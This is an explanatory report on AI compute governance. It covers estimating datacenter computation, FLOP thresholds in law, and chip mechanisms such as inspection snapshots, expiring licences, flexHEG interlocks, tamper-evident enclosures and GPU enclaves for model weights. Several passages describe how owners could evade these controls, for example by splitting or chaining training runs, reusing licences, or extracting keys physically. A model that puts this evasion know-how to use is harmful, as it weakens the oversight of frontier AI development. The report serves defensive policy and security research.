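Estimating a datacenter's computation from its power use requires a guess about which chips it contains, because satellite images don't show them. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole datacenter draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run about 700,000 H100s. If it instead used Nvidia's later B200s, which are rated at 1,000 watts each and are more than twice as fast, it would provide over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users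 Documentation* addresses a similar problem in converting OpenAI's yearly power figures to computation. It assumes that the company's new chips match the mix Nvidia was selling, with some delay.

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking by power put Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, first among operating AI datacenters, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Rankings depend on whether they count only this equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months. Together, these rates imply that computation per watt grew about 40 percent a year. Cottier's trend rests on only ten past record-holders, so one delayed building could shift it noticeably.

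In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the chips delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the hub covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Trends can still be measured with more than half of the compute missing, but the gap is a serious problem for anyone trying to find a hidden site.

### FLOP thresholds in law

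Lawmakers adopted training FLOP to decide which models to regulate. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second but did not specify a number format. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, or 50,000 at 8 bits. American export controls on chips reduce this ambiguity by multiplying the operations per second by the number of bits, so an H100 gets about the same score in either format.

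The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which has applied since August 2025. A general-purpose model that took more than this to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts either method of estimation and asks for a result accurate to within 30 percent. That is a reasonable standard for a company with its own logs, but outsiders usually can't come close to it.

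California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 10,000 chips in the worked example would pass the European threshold after 29 days and the Californian one after 289. Epoch's estimate puts Grok 4 well above both.

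Public records can expose a false declaration only if the error is large. If a company declared 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that really took 5 × 10²⁶, analysts who knew roughly which cluster it used would probably notice. They could not tell whether a run declared at 9 × 10²⁵ had crossed 10²⁶. To find out, they would need the company's logs or a way to check declared workloads from outside the chips, which a later section describes.

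### Does training computation still indicate capability?

Even a perfect count of training FLOP would be useful only if it helped predict what a model can do, and this link has weakened. The oldest reason is that algorithms have improved. In 2020, Koehler and colleagues summarised OpenAI research which found that AI systems had become 25 times more efficient at the same tasks since 2012. The models that fall under a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, worried that within a decade or two people might train dangerous models on home computers.

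Reinforcement learning makes computation harder to count. The model generates many attempts at each problem, at about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, and the developer then trains it on some of them at 6 FLOP. The total depends on the number and length of the attempts, and companies seldom publish either. The hardware method is also less reliable here, because memory limits the speed of generation, so an analyst who assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout will probably get too high a figure.

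A training threshold doesn't count computation used at answer time. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies on one problem, without adding to its training total. Li's figures suggest that the capacity to do this is growing faster than raw arithmetic. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for fixed thresholds to work well.

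Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds a few months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), as a first filter. They argued that a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests should then determine what precautions each model needs. Training computation is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because small firms fall well below the threshold without having to prove anything. On efficiency, Heim told Wiblin that the best-resourced developers would remain ahead, and that their models could help defend against the rest. He expected this to gain time but did not promise that it would last.

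The filter argument answers only the half of the objection that concerns harmless models above the threshold, since testing can clear them. Dangerous models below the threshold never reach the tests. The EU's law partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

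## Chip designs that report on or restrict their own use

Several proposals would have an accelerator keep an internal record of its work that its owner could not easily change, or stop working if its owner broke a rule. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from design studies, which can show that a mechanism is coherent and which assumptions it depends on, but not that it would survive a determined attacker.

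### Snapshots for an inspector

While a chip trains a model, its memory holds a shard of the model's weights. The shard depends on everything the run has done so far, so Shavit proposed using it as a fingerprint of the run. The scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard to the owner's storage.
2. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard. This is a short string that anyone can calculate from the data, but nobody can find different data that gives the same string. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to.
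3. For every run, the owner keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training data, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to that shard. The two sides test the transcript by repeating parts of the run, and the inspector checks whether the run broke any rules.

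The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just before each snapshot.

The inspector can sample because one incriminating chip is enough. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and, over a year, spends 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training beyond a legal limit. At full speed this occupies about 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total. Each of them has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one snapshot in a month, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.8 percent chance of holding evidence. If q is that chance and p is the desired probability of detection, then

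inspections needed ≈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

The inspector has to examine about 60 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. Smaller runs require far more inspections, about 24,300 a year to catch one the size of GPT-3 in the same company. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the limit can't be used to show a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach about twice the limit.

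Several owners could also split a training run so that each contributes only a few chips. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they all had a single owner. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can do 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

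These figures depend on the firmware working as intended and being able to find the weights. Different training programs store weights in different parts of memory. Accelerators also run climate models and other work unrelated to AI. Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The scheme also needs a register of every chip's owner.

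### Licences that run out

Inspectors can't check a datacenter they don't know about. Offline licensing addresses this gap by requiring regular permission for each chip to keep working normally, so smuggled or stolen chips soon stop working or slow down. CNAS discussed the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, and O'Gara and colleagues explain a version that James Petrie worked out in 2024.

A regulator or manufacturer issues a licence for a fixed amount of work and signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. A meter counts the work, and when the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until it receives another. Licences are small files that can be delivered by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

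Each licence works on only one chip, so an owner cannot use it on others. It carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number it has already used or passed. Petrie chose to meter clock cycles, which are fairly easy to count and roughly track the operations used in training. A chip could instead meter energy use or transfers to memory, and one with several meters would be harder to cheat.

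Parts of this already exist in commercial products. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on chips its customers have bought, and Shavit notes that Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But an owner who managed to reset the stored serial number could use an old licence forever. A count of clock cycles doesn't show what the chip was computing, so the regulator would have to require other evidence before issuing each new licence.

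### The flexible guarantee

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let the parties to an agreement change the rules after the chips are in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) credits the original concept to David Dalrymple, a co-author. A flexHEG has two parts. A guarantee processor, a small computer next to the accelerator, checks the accelerator's work against the rules. A secure enclosure around the processor and accelerator detects tampering.

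The guarantee processor can sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train" without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block work that breaks a rule. It can be much slower than the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests giving it enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's total.

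The guarantee processor's location determines what it can monitor. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, which places the processor on the path that all data and instructions take into the accelerator. There it can stop work as well as observe it, and nobody has to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

An interlock built beside the accelerator's memory would have access to the most information, but it would have to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, and up to 900 gigabytes a second with other accelerators over its fastest links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would use about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the links about 3 percent. They consider an overhead of 1 or 2 percent acceptable in ordinary circumstances, so an interlock in this position would probably need dedicated encryption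 circuits. It would also need the chipmaker's help.

The alternative is to put the interlock in the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Outside engineers could replace this card without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already installs its own. Modern cards can encrypt traffic and contain programmable processors. However, a guarantee processor on the card would not directly observe traffic between accelerators in the same server. It could request readings of their memory, but a sophisticated attacker might falsify them in transit. Petrie and Aarne still recommend the card as the most promising place for outside developers to start.

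The rules are software. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it, for example five out of seven states, and major changes could require more signatures than minor ones. To stop owners from ignoring updates, each accelerator would also need a new licence every few months, and the licence would specify the oldest permitted version of the rules.

The parties could also agree on a minimum level of use that no later update could take away. This would protect owners from a hostile majority, but no one could patch a security flaw in the permanent part without the users' cooperation.

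### Counting FLOP across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail, a limit on the total computation behind a model. Accelerators constantly exchange results, so a simple running total counts some of the work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. A then adds its own 2,000 again and gets 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000.

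Their solution is to keep a separate entry for every accelerator:

1. The operator switches all the accelerators off and on again to clear their memory, and every interlock starts with a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Each interlock counts the FLOP of its own accelerator and keeps a log of every accelerator whose work has contributed to the data it holds.
3. It attaches this log to all the data it sends.
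4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher figure.

In the example, B's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When A receives it, A's log shows the same two entries, which total 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange.

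An owner could still cheat by finishing one run, exporting the weights and importing them as "training data" for a supposedly new run. To prevent this, the interlocks could hash all incoming data and require an auditor to vouch for it, or require proof that the data is at least a few months old. If each run may use 10²⁶ FLOP and data must be three months old, chaining runs together to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 30 months.

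The design assumes that each interlock can count its own accelerator's FLOP from performance counters, the program code or power use, but getting an accurate local count is a large part of the problem. It may also miss work whose results never leave an accelerator, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning for a model to learn from. These attempts can be a substantial part of the computation in reinforcement learning.

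### Covers that detect a drill

The guarantee processor is only useful if the owner cannot rewire it, and so the whole design depends on the enclosure.

Makers of banking security modules have traditionally wrapped the electronics in a fine mesh of conductive tracks. Drilling through the mesh breaks a track, and a monitoring circuit then erases the keys. The circuit needs battery power from the factory onwards. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues report in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that makers usually ship these devices in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat and vibration in transit can set off false alarms. One IBM model has an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C.

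The cover that Immler and colleagues built in 2019 doesn't need a battery. Small manufacturing differences give each cover a unique pattern of capacitance, the ability to hold electric charge, between its tracks. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures these capacitances, calculates a key from them and discards the key, keeping only some data for correcting small measurement errors later. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for broken or touching tracks, measures again and recalculates the key, which unlocks the device's data. Drilling through the cover while the power is off changes the measurements, so the data stays locked. The circuit also monitors the cover for damage while the device is running.

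An inspector could test such a cover by asking the device to sign a message, since without the key there is no valid signature.

Immler and colleagues made 115 of these covers, each about 14 centimetres square, with ordinary flexible-circuit technology and tried some physical attacks on them. The work provides engineering evidence, but its scope is narrow because they considered only attempts to penetrate the mesh with holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide. They also wrote that "there will always be some attack possible".

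Accelerators also need far more cooling than a banking module, since an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting the heat out through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, or through a heat exchanger at the boundary. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but technicians could not open it for repairs. Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's Llama 3 data. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have a failure about once a month, and the owner would have to include spares or let somebody break the seal.

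TamperSec, the startup whose staff attended the Berkeley workshop, is trying to build enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes a product that would stop attackers from altering chips at the nanometre scale, stealing weights or disabling on-chip mechanisms. The company wanted an engineer to design sensor layers and conductive traces, so its approach is probably related to the older meshes. The notice describes a planned product and is not evidence that an enclosure has withstood an attack.

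Designers also have to decide what should happen when an enclosure detects an intruder. Erasing the keys protects secrets, but an owner who only wants an unrestricted accelerator may not mind losing the keys. The alternative is to destroy the chip. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) presented tests of commercial detonators, costing about $9 each, on Nvidia P100s. The results were mixed, although the talk's summary describes the method as reliable. Of six tests that used only a detonator, two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, and three failed or had no clear effect. Placement seems to have mattered more than the type of detonator.

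### What hardware-security academics consider open

Immler and several other hardware-security academics wrote the 2025 report with O'Gara, Kulp and Petrie. It mainly argues that researchers still need to test whether existing components, such as secure memory and counters, can resist tampering by an owner with a state's budget. Much of the research on tampering concerns smartcards and other low-power chips, whereas accelerators draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Testing the old methods on accelerators may require cooperation from the companies that design them.

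O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how to protect a chip while it has no power, issue licences for hundreds of thousands of chips, and replace a broken unit in a cluster whose membership is fixed. An attacker could get around limits on cluster size by compromising just a few devices and using them to connect supposedly separate clusters for one training run.

Operators might notice false alarms before any other problem. If each accelerator had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have nearly three a day. If every false alarm destroyed a $25,000 chip, the cluster would lose about $25 million of hardware a year.

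Attackers can image a chip's circuits with electron microscopes and alter them with focused ion beams, and both tools are getting cheaper. More complex chips make it harder for attackers to find the right circuit to attack, but also harder for defenders to find a hidden malicious circuit.

### Why other engineers are doubtful

Andrew "bunnie" Huang designs open hardware and publishes attacks on his own devices. In *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, about a pocket-sized device for secure applications, he calls tamper resistance "a largely unsolved problem". A laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment and trained staff has a good chance of recovering a key from virtually any memory that keeps its contents without power. The hard part is locating the key on the chip. Once someone has done this for a particular model, Huang estimates that extracting the key from each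 further device takes days and costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Huang was writing about hardware in general, some years ago, and did not test an AI accelerator. His argument also affects some of the proposals more than others. A stolen key defeats any mechanism that relies on signed reports, but a licensed chip can check licences with a public key, which is useless to a thief. The owner would have to alter the chip instead, which may be harder.

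Baker and colleagues set out six reasons to doubt the security features of current and next-generation AI chips. Two of these are that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken hardware protections made by leading companies, and that chipmakers rarely invite outside experts to attack their products before release. Nvidia's GPUs also lack a separate region used only for security functions, which the interviewed experts often recommended.

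The other reasons are harder to address. Security can slow a chip down or delay its release, and companies sell chips on performance. The verifier may distrust the designer or the factory, and the prover controls the building where the chip runs. Finally, nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is more than Nvidia's revenue from computing products in the year to January 2025. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million datacenter GPUs in 2023 alone, so replacing the chips affected by a flaw found today could cost much more.

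They conclude that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have unfixable flaws that owners can exploit. They allow that current features might be good enough, and point out that some companies have improved. For example, iPhone owners once routinely broke the phone's startup protection, but publicly known methods no longer work on phones with recent software.

### Backdoors and the power to switch chips off

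The harder a chip is to tamper with, the more its owners depend on whoever sets its rules. A government that issues licences could withhold them from a rival state or companies it dislikes, and a hacker who broke into the licensing office could do the same. A reporting mechanism could send out more information than its makers admit. O'Gara and colleagues add that even the fear of leaks could make AI developers hurry to stay ahead.

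The main precedent for these designs is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment. It had a backdoor that let government agencies access voice messages. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

The flexHEG designers rely on open plans, which anyone could compare with scans of randomly chosen guarantee processors. A device could also contain processors from three manufacturers and act only when at least two of them agreed. Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. For licensing, Baker and colleagues propose that a small set of the prover's own chips could approve licences while the verifier watches. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

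The companies that make the best-certified enclosures publish very little about how they work, because secrecy is part of the protection. Openness is hard to combine with this practice, because a flexHEG enclosure would have to resist attackers who have read its plans.

Supporters also argue that the hardware could protect privacy better than ordinary inspections. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* points out that an outsider can't be confident a test result came from the model in question without access to sensitive information. Chips that signed the results could assure outsiders of this while keeping the model private.

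### The case for imperfect protection

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that rules work only if governments can be sure that no credible attempt to break them would succeed. But a year later, Petrie and colleagues accepted that early versions might have to compromise on security.

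Their case for going ahead anyway relies on inspection. An attacker has to tamper with every chip in a hidden run, while the inspector needs to find only one of them. Extracting the keys from 4,000 accelerators would cost $80 million at $20,000 a chip, a figure in line with Huang's estimate for other hardware. A state could afford that, but if the attack left marks, the 60 random inspections Shavit calls for would have about a 90 percent chance of finding a damaged chip. Huang's post supports this part of the argument. He expects an attack on a sealed Precursor to be noticeable, and tells users to draw something by hand on tissue paper, seal their device with clear glue, and lay the paper over the glue while it is wet.

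Extra layers of defence could make attacks even harder. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that one successful attack does not work on every chip. They also suggest relying on operators replacing accelerators after about three years, which limits the time attackers have. Baker and colleagues treat on-chip features as one of six layers of verification.

None of this would stop a state that no longer minds being caught. Only a mechanism that disables the chips could, and that kind has the least supporting evidence and the greatest potential for abuse.

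### What engineers have built

Published work up to mid-2026 includes parts of these designs, but apparently no complete flexHEG running on accelerators in a working datacenter. Immler's covers exist, but for electronics that run much cooler than accelerators. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which is far less than an interlock would monitor. A team listed in the PL Network directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other events. The detonator tests covered only the last step, which comes after something else has detected an intruder. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still treated tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware as proposals.

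Companies' own security needs now create some demand for secure chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that run only signed code and protect a model even during a physical attack. Chips built to meet it would supply some of what flexHEG needs, but they would protect the owner's secrets, and a verifier would still have to guard against the owner.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that a serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. If such a project went smoothly, deployment might take two to four years. Building the mechanism into the accelerators would take longer, because older chips would remain useful for frontier work. They estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts, so one that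 began at the end of 2026 would finish the changeover between 2030 and 2034.

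## Secure enclaves for model weights

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to include a secure enclave, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a blog post from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory. Cloud providers already rent out machines that use it. Engineers call running software inside an enclave "confidential computing". The evidence about it comes from products, vendors' documents, benchmarks and outside security reviews.

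### How a locked model answers a question

Encryption protects a file on a disk, but an accelerator can't do arithmetic with weights it can't read. Some cryptographic methods work directly on encrypted data, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the AI company behind the Claude models. Their design allows decryption only inside an enclave:

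1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key goes to a separate key server.
2. A machine in the datacenter starts the enclave, and its hardware produces an attestation of the software inside.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It includes the public key in the attestation and sends this to the key server.
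4. The key server checks the attestation against a list of software that the owner has approved. If it matches, the server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Nobody else in the datacenter can read the reply, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

Suppose a hospital then sends the model a patient's notes. The hospital's software requests the enclave's attestation, checks it, and encrypts the notes with the public key in the attestation. The datacenter's ordinary machines pass the notes along but can't read them. In the server, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the notes, splits them into tokens, and encrypts the tokens before sending them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in its own protected memory and runs the model. The answer returns by the same route. Protecting only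 the GPU would leave the notes and the weights exposed on the main processor, which also handles them in readable form.

Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. This reduces how much the parties need to trust one another, but does not remove that need.

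| Stage | Whom the others trust | What they trust them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Model owner | Leave no unprotected copy elsewhere |
| Attestation | Makers of the processor and GPU | Keep signing keys secret and report the software correctly |
| Releasing the key | Whoever runs the key server | Approve only the agreed software and hardware |
| Carrying the request | Datacenter operator | Keep the service running |
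| Decryption and inference | Whoever wrote and compiled the enclave's program | Not leak or log the weights or the notes |

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key server runs. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the list of approved software and obtain the key. If the owner runs the key server on its own machines, it has to secure a connection over an outside network and do some difficult engineering. The server could also run inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this, but some current enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. Wherever the server runs, the owner has to remove old enclave programs from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run an outdated version with a known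 flaw, and the server would accept it as approved software and release the key.

The program inside the enclave can read everything, so each party wants to know what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the source code. They also suggest that each party compile the code separately and compare the results, in case whoever built the working copy added something. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* recommends that the parties agree on signed software and rules for releasing keys, with full source review only for deployments that need high assurance.

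### How the idea entered AI safety

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft was an early and strong endorsement of confidential computing. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many of the measures for stopping theft by states, but RAND found "overwhelming agreement" on this one. It considered the technology feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024, and set conditions for its use. The enclave should generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers, and resist physical attack. RAND noted that existing GPU enclaves did not meet the last condition.

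OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* made a similar case in May 2024. Model weights are useful mainly while they are online, where thieves can try to reach them, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet can be kept offline. OpenAI called for accelerators that could prove they were genuine and keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip. Each accelerator would also have its own cryptographic identity, so that a company could encrypt a model to run only on particular GPUs. OpenAI pointed out that enclaves on ordinary processors have "had their share of vulnerabilities" and that success on GPUs was far from certain.

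Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND study. A year later the company, since renamed Irregular, published the design guide with Anthropic. The guide covers running finished models, but it also suggests that a company might keep its most dangerous models inside enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. It sets out principles and does not describe Anthropic's own systems.

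This work created jobs for hardware engineers inside AI companies. OpenAI advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* with at least ten years' experience in hardware security or in designing hardware and software together. The engineer would work with partners to make their hardware meet OpenAI's trusted-computing requirements. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for secure execution paths in processors and accelerators and for kill switches in AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

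In a May 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, argued that besides protecting secrets, a datacenter could use attestation to prove claims about itself to outsiders. An AI company could show a regulator that it was meeting its security requirements from moment to moment. Eventually, a state might prove that a model was running with certain safeguards, or that it reasoned in text humans could read, without revealing the weights.

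Aarne thought this would take more than enclaves. He wanted to combine attestations from all of a datacenter's equipment with tamper-evident cameras outsiders could view and access controls they could verify. He also wanted precise standards, because a law or an agreement can't require something nobody has defined. Engineers are working on parts of this. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at the US standards agency NIST (2026) included a talk by two people from the computer maker HPE on enclaves and attestation among several parties.

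### What companies have deployed

Apple, Google and Meta run confidential AI services in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. They use these services mainly to assure users that the company running the model can't read their data. The same technology can protect weights, but a service that hides a user's messages from Google does not necessarily hide the model from Google's engineers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting weights as separate goals that need separate designs.

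Google's Private AI Compute, which lets phones use larger models in the cloud, protects data with two kinds of hardware. It uses enclaves based on AMD technology to isolate memory and processing from the host machine. It serves language models on a hardened version of Google's own TPU platform, whose protections Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE". A company that serves one model on both GPUs and TPUs therefore depends on two security designs, and a thief can attack whichever is weaker.

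Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute. *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025) covered the architecture and then selected components in detail. The reviewers found a side channel, an unintended leak of information, in the timing of a relay that hides users' internet addresses. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use it to identify a user. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret. NCC Group described its coverage as reasonable but listed limits for several components, including the relay and the attestation between the frontend and the model servers.

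NCC Group also tested Google's Confidential Space, a more general enclave service, in a production environment in spring 2025. An NCC Group summary describes the work as primarily dynamic testing, meaning tests on the running system. These reviews are better evidence than a vendor's own description, though the vendor paid for them and chose what they covered. Neither review tested whether a state could steal a frontier model's weights.

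Some newer products are designed to protect weights from customers. Nvidia has published a reference architecture for AI companies that want to install their models on a customer's premises. The model arrives encrypted, and a key server releases the key after attestation. This lets the customer keep its data in-house while the AI company retains control of its weights.

The Canadian AI company Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in enclaves and uses an Intel service to check attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The service is independent of the cloud provider, but if the enclave runs on an Intel processor, Intel is checking a signature made by its own chip.

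### The cost in speed

Encryption takes time, and published measurements of the delay differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two small models on a rented H100 with confidential mode on and off. With it on, the first word of an answer took 22 percent longer to arrive for one model and 28 percent longer for the other. The paper reports that total output fell by 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but it calculates these figures relative to the slower speed in confidential mode. Relative to normal speed, output fell by about 15 and 17 percent.

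The larger model's output also stopped growing sooner in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode. Wang and colleagues advise operators to plan for 15 to 25 percent extra capacity.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss from confidential computing of 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference on eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent in some configurations.

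In confidential mode, the main processor sends the GPU its instructions through an encrypted channel, which adds delay. Sending one instruction took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a simulated model that needed 181 instructions to produce each token, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as a single package, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

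The other cause is traffic between GPUs, which programmers can reduce but not eliminate. Inference on a model with 229 billion parameters slowed by about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight, because eight GPUs exchange more data. Training on one server with the weights kept in an enclave throughout slowed by 10 to 13 percent, because it requires much more communication. Inference is therefore close to the 1 or 2 percent overhead that Petrie and Aarne considered acceptable for on-chip mechanisms, but training is far above it.

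Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of small losses, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published the bad results too. They also show how easily such tests go wrong, since an early run measured a 16 percent loss for a workload that really lost 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. Wang and colleagues did not record where their delays arose, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the studies comes from the newer chip and how much from better software.

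Neither study measured traffic between servers, which matters for the largest models and for nearly all frontier training. They also didn't cover Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 newer GPUs that is now in full production.

Confidential mode can also interfere with compute accounting. Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling tools in this mode because they could leak what the GPU is working on. A verifier who relied on an accelerator's performance counters to count FLOP might therefore find them turned off when the prover uses the mode to protect its secrets.

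### Owners who can open the server

The makers of commercial enclaves designed them mainly to stop remote attackers and curious administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry consortium's definition of confidential computing, under which access by a machine's owner or operator should be "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on the value of what the attacker could steal. RAND cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a state might value a more dangerous model at far more than it cost to train.

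In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated enclaves from Intel and AMD, and with them the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD replied that their products' threat models exclude attacks requiring physical access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about one of the attacks, Intel said the research did not change this position. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels, and Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need "deep physical access" among the risks its product does not fully eliminate.

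The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard the data center. It is less reasonable for Nvidia's plan for installing models on customers' premises, because a customer who owns the server can open it. The AI company then depends partly on contracts and on the customer not wanting to attack the hardware. The position is hardest to reconcile with early governance proposals, which assumed that a chip's owner could be prevented from extracting its secrets. The 2025 attacks confirmed limits that CNAS and RAND had already described.

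Every server that runs a model can decrypt all or much of it. A thief may therefore need to compromise only one server, or the few that together hold a single copy, whereas someone hiding a training run would have to tamper with thousands of chips. OpenAI's idea of encrypting a model for particular GPUs would also help, because the owner could limit the model to machines in well-guarded buildings.

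### Where enclaves still help

Most thieves can't take a server apart, so an enclave improves security for an AI company protecting its own models even if it would fail against an attacker who had the hardware in a laboratory. It can stop a hacker who controls the datacenter's software, a cloud administrator who misuses a password, or someone who copies the encrypted weights from storage. It can also keep weights from most of the company's own employees. The company then needs guards and locked racks to stop the smaller number of people who can touch the machines.

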